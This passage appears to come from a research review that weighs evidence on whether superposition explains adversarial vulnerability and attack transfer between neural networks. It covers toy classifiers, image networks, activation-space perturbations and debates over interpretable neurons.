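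This match is weaker evidence for the role of superposition than it looks. The network is linear, so Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j) is the input gradient of the difference between two scores. PGD follows gradients, so the two should agree whether or not any features overlap. An independent replication supports this reading, with cosines of 1.00 in all three settings. It also found the same close match in a network with a separate dimension for every class, where the attacks followed the predicted direction but failed.

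### Removing the overlap

Changing the amount of superposition gives better evidence. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. In such a network, an attacker can change the prediction only by adding evidence for another class, which also changes the correct answer.

The table gives accuracy under attack as the researchers packed more classes into each dimension, with the replication's figures alongside.

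| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The individual figures differ by up to 19 points, partly because the replication trained its networks four times as long and used a stronger attack, but every column shows the same downward trend.

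The number of classes also rises down each column, which alone might make a task easier to attack. The table allows a rough check. The less crowded network, with ten classes in five dimensions, had 87.2% accuracy under attack, while the one with eight classes in two dimensions had 11.1%. The replication shows the same pattern (70.5% and 18.7%), so overlap does cause the vulnerability in these networks.

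### When two networks arrange their features alike

The arrangement of the directions depends partly on chance. If classes are active independently of each other, many arrangements work equally well, and different random starts can lead to different ones. When certain classes are often active together, interference between them does more damage, so training favours arrangements that keep their directions apart. Correlations in the data could therefore push separately trained networks towards the same arrangement.

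Stevinson and colleagues tested this with three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, each class had a partner, and their inputs tended to be active together. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours on the ring tended to be active together. They trained ten networks on each kind of data and compared all 45 pairs within each kind. They measured how similar two networks were by listing the cosines between every two class vectors in each network, then correlating the two lists.

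| Correlations in the data | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Between partners | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Around the ring | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

Attacks go from almost never transferring to almost always transferring. The 5% transfer rate is surprising because those networks learned the same task from the same kind of data, and nearly all were accurate. An attack that adds evidence for the new class and removes evidence for the old one would work on all of them, but it would soon change the correct answer. That leaves attacks that exploit interference between features, which differs from network to network.

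The theory behind this result is simple. Suppose one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, so that Wₑ becomes QWₑ and each w_c becomes Qw_c, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The best perturbation for the second network is

(QWₑ)ᵀ(Qw_k − Qw_j) = WₑᵀQᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

because QᵀQ is the identity. Rotation preserves every overlap, so the two networks have the same best perturbation. But the same cancellation shows that they give identical scores on every input. They are one function stored in two ways, and they must share every attack. The experiment adds something the theorem can't, which is that correlations in the data bring separately trained networks close to this state.

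Superposition may also explain the measured alignment of gradients between models. In a linear network, two models with the same overlaps between features have the same input gradients, so the superposition and gradient alignment accounts of transfer are compatible.

However, the three kinds of data differ in more than the arrangements they produce. When neighbours on the ring tend to be active together, evidence for one class can also be weak evidence that the correct class is nearby. That gives the networks a shared predictive pattern that a small perturbation can reverse, similar to the non-robust features Ilyas and colleagues described. Such patterns could explain some of the rise to 98%. A cleaner test would check, within one kind of data, whether pairs of networks with more similar arrangements share more attacks. The data with partners would suit this test because its transfer rate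 had a standard deviation of 18 points.

The replication found the same rise in similarity and transfer across the three kinds of data, although its figures for the two correlated kinds differed from the originals, which it attributes to different settings. Stevinson and colleagues report that partners end up perpendicular to each other, but in the replication this happened only when the network had spare dimensions. In a tight bottleneck, strongly linked partners moved together until they shared a single direction. Correlations still constrained the arrangement, but the arrangement they favoured depended on how much room the network had.

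### Image classifiers: attack structure, not transfer

To see whether this applies to images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with a narrow layer inserted just before the class scores. They tested whether attacks have the structure that the theory predicts, and whether networks trained from different random starts arrange their class vectors in similar ways. They didn't measure transfer in these experiments.

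For the first question, the researchers compared two lists for each successful attack. The first contains the change in each class's score caused by the perturbation, estimated from the gradients at the pixels. The second contains the predicted change for each class c, w_c·(w_t − w_s), where s is the original class and t is the new one. They excluded s and t because those two would match almost automatically. An attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the "ship" score and lowered the "horse" score, as predicted.

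On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the lists was 0.89 with 2 dimensions and 0.16 with 10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. ResNet-50 and a third architecture, MLP-Mixer, showed the same trend. Vision transformers with no narrow layer also showed it when strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, confined their activations to fewer dimensions.

Some of this trend follows from geometry alone. A perturbation moves the narrow layer's activations by some vector d, which changes the score of class c by about w_c·d. The two lists match whenever d points roughly along w_t − w_s, and a successful attack from s to t must move at least partly that way. In a two-dimensional layer, d can stray in only one other independent direction, compared with nine in a ten-dimensional layer. Narrowing the layer would therefore raise the correlation even if interference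 played no part in the attack's success.

A more awkward result is that widening the layer did not make the transformers any safer. The researchers attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 2/255:

| Dimensions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that vulnerability is not just a symptom of low capacity, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack stayed low. But the figures are also evidence against class-vector overlap as the main cause. With 10 dimensions, the average size of the cosine between two class vectors was only 0.12. Ten vectors spread as far apart as possible have cosines of −1/9, or about −0.11, so there was very little overlap left to remove. Attacks disappeared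 at this point in the artificial networks, but they still succeeded on most images in the transformers. The features that matter may overlap in earlier layers, which the experiment did not cover, or the attacks may exploit something else.

Networks trained from different random starts arranged their class vectors very similarly, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.9 on CIFAR-100. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, ended up close together. This fits the account of transfer, which requires similar arrangements.

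The similarity disappeared when the researchers took a transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was close to 100%, and the class vectors spread out evenly in an order that differed from one random start to the next. They suggest that the earlier networks agreed because they all confused the same classes, and that nothing determines the order in a network that makes almost no confusions. If perturbations still transfer between these fine-tuned networks, the arrangement of class vectors can't be the reason. Testing this would take little compute, and the networks already exist.

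Klause and Bunzel found no consistent link between internal similarity and transfer. Their test was weak, but it came closer to a direct check on ordinary networks because it measured similarity with centred kernel alignment, which ignores rotations, as the theory requires.

Stevinson and colleagues argue that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and they expect it to matter most where capacity is tight. The results from the artificial networks support this limited claim.

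### Does robust training reduce superposition?

If superposition makes networks vulnerable to attacks, training a network to resist them should reduce superposition. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested both whether superposition affects vulnerability and whether training against attacks affects superposition. Their artificial network compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. The network stores more features when each is active less often, so the researchers could increase or decrease superposition by changing how often the features were active.

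More superposition generally meant more vulnerability, except that vulnerability dropped when features settled into opposite pairs, with two features sharing one axis and pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension, and among the networks the researchers compared, the adversarially trained ones had about half the average interference. These networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are safer than others, which agrees with the comparison of models A and B.

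Nobody can count the true features of a real network, so the evidence from ResNet-18 is indirect. It comes from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A sparse autoencoder should be less accurate when more features share the layer. The more robust the ResNet-18, the more accurately sparse autoencoders rebuilt its activations.

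Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation for this, but robust training may simplify the activations, for instance by confining most of their variation to fewer dimensions. Simpler activations are easier to rebuild whether or not features overlap. In real networks, the researchers could also test only how robustness affects superposition, because they had no way to change superposition and measure the effect on attacks. They suspect that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, but accept that their experiments can't show this. They list transfer among the phenomena that a theory should explain, but did not test it.

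### Perturbing activations instead of pixels

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still respond differently to a change made directly to their activations. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove this with a model whose output is f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the list of activations in some layer. A second model stores the same information differently. Its activations are Q⁻¹φ(x) for some invertible matrix Q, and its output weights are Qᵀw. Its output is

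(Qᵀw)·Q⁻¹φ(x) = w·QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w·φ(x)

The two models agree on every input, including every perturbed input, so any change to the pixels has the same effect on both.

If we instead add a vector δ to the activations, the first model's output changes by w·δ and the second's by (Qᵀw)·δ. These changes are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, which an arbitrary Q will not satisfy.

The simplest case is two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. Suppose the first model has activations (2, 5) and weights (1, 0), and the second has activations (5, 2) and weights (0, 1). Both give an output of 2. Subtracting 3 from the first activation in each model lowers the first model's output to −1 but leaves the second model's output at 2, because the second model's output depends only on its other neuron.

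If Q is a random rotation or reflection, one can work out how much of the attack survives. The best δ for the first model points along w, and the fraction of its effect that reaches the second model is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. In a layer with H dimensions, this fraction averages zero, because the change helps the second model as often as it hurts it. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2/(πH)), or 0.035 when H is 512. The chance that it is even as large as 0.2 in either direction is below one in 10,000. (The paper describes the size of the effect as shrinking exponentially with H. The size shrinks only with the square root of H. It is the chance of a strong effect that shrinks exponentially.)

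Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make the network assign all of them to another chosen class. Perturbations added to the pixels worked about as well on networks left out of the attack as on those used to compute them, or slightly less well. Perturbations added to the activations of a hidden layer worked on the attacked networks but rarely on the others. Computing them on up to seven networks at once made no apparent difference. Layer 1 was a partial exception, perhaps because separately trained networks still process images similarly at that stage.

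The failure in hidden layers is expected for networks whose neurons have no common order. The success in pixel space may be partly due to large perturbation budgets, which ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 in the ℓ∞ norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is about four times the usual 16/255, and the largest would let an attacker replace the image completely.

Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in language models and in models that combine images with text. The 2026 version of their paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that aligning the models' internal spaces restores transfer.

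This is consistent with the success of feature-level attacks such as FIA and BFA, which change only pixels. The target computes its own activations from the changed image. In the two-model example, suppose a change to the pixels moves the surrogate's activations by Δ. It moves the target's activations by Q⁻¹Δ, so the target's output changes by (Qᵀw)·Q⁻¹Δ = w·Δ, the same as the surrogate's. The attacker doesn't need to know where the target stores a feature, as long as the target responds to the same pattern in the image.

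### Do clean neurons rule out overlap?

The case for superposition rested in part on neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image network that reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread this evidence. The neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early convolutional image network, had looked like arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that roughly 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

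Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme suggests the same. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to a language model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions. For example, one promotes the name "John" sometimes for the author of the fourth Gospel and sometimes for a password-cracking tool.

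These findings weaken the idea that networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons, but they are much weaker evidence about whether directions overlap. In the artificial classifier that Stevinson and colleagues attacked, every input has exactly one meaning, and the overlap arises in the next step, where the network compresses many inputs into fewer dimensions. A transformer does something similar when its neurons add their outputs to the residual stream, a shared list of activations that runs through all the layers and has far fewer dimensions than the network has neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, likewise expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not among the neurons.

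The class scores of an image network provide a plainer example. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet scores from 512 activations, so its class vectors can't all be perpendicular, even if each neuron represents a single feature. If the vectors were spread as evenly as possible, the typical cosine between two of them would be only about 0.03. But these small overlaps add up when an attacker changes the evidence for many classes at once. If the attacker could adjust the evidence for each class separately, changing the other 999 together would move one class's score 98% as far, per unit of ℓ2 length, as changing that class's own evidence.

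This is also why evidence from ordinary inputs may not carry over to attacked ones. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its loss by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), points out that this figure comes from a single model. It found across 23 models that larger ones need more neurons for each word or word fragment, but a smaller share of their total. These tests measure how much weak activations matter on normal text, where their effects are mostly uncoordinated. An adversarial perturbation could make many weak activations push in the same direction. Removing those activations while a network processes attacked images would show how much the attack relies on them.
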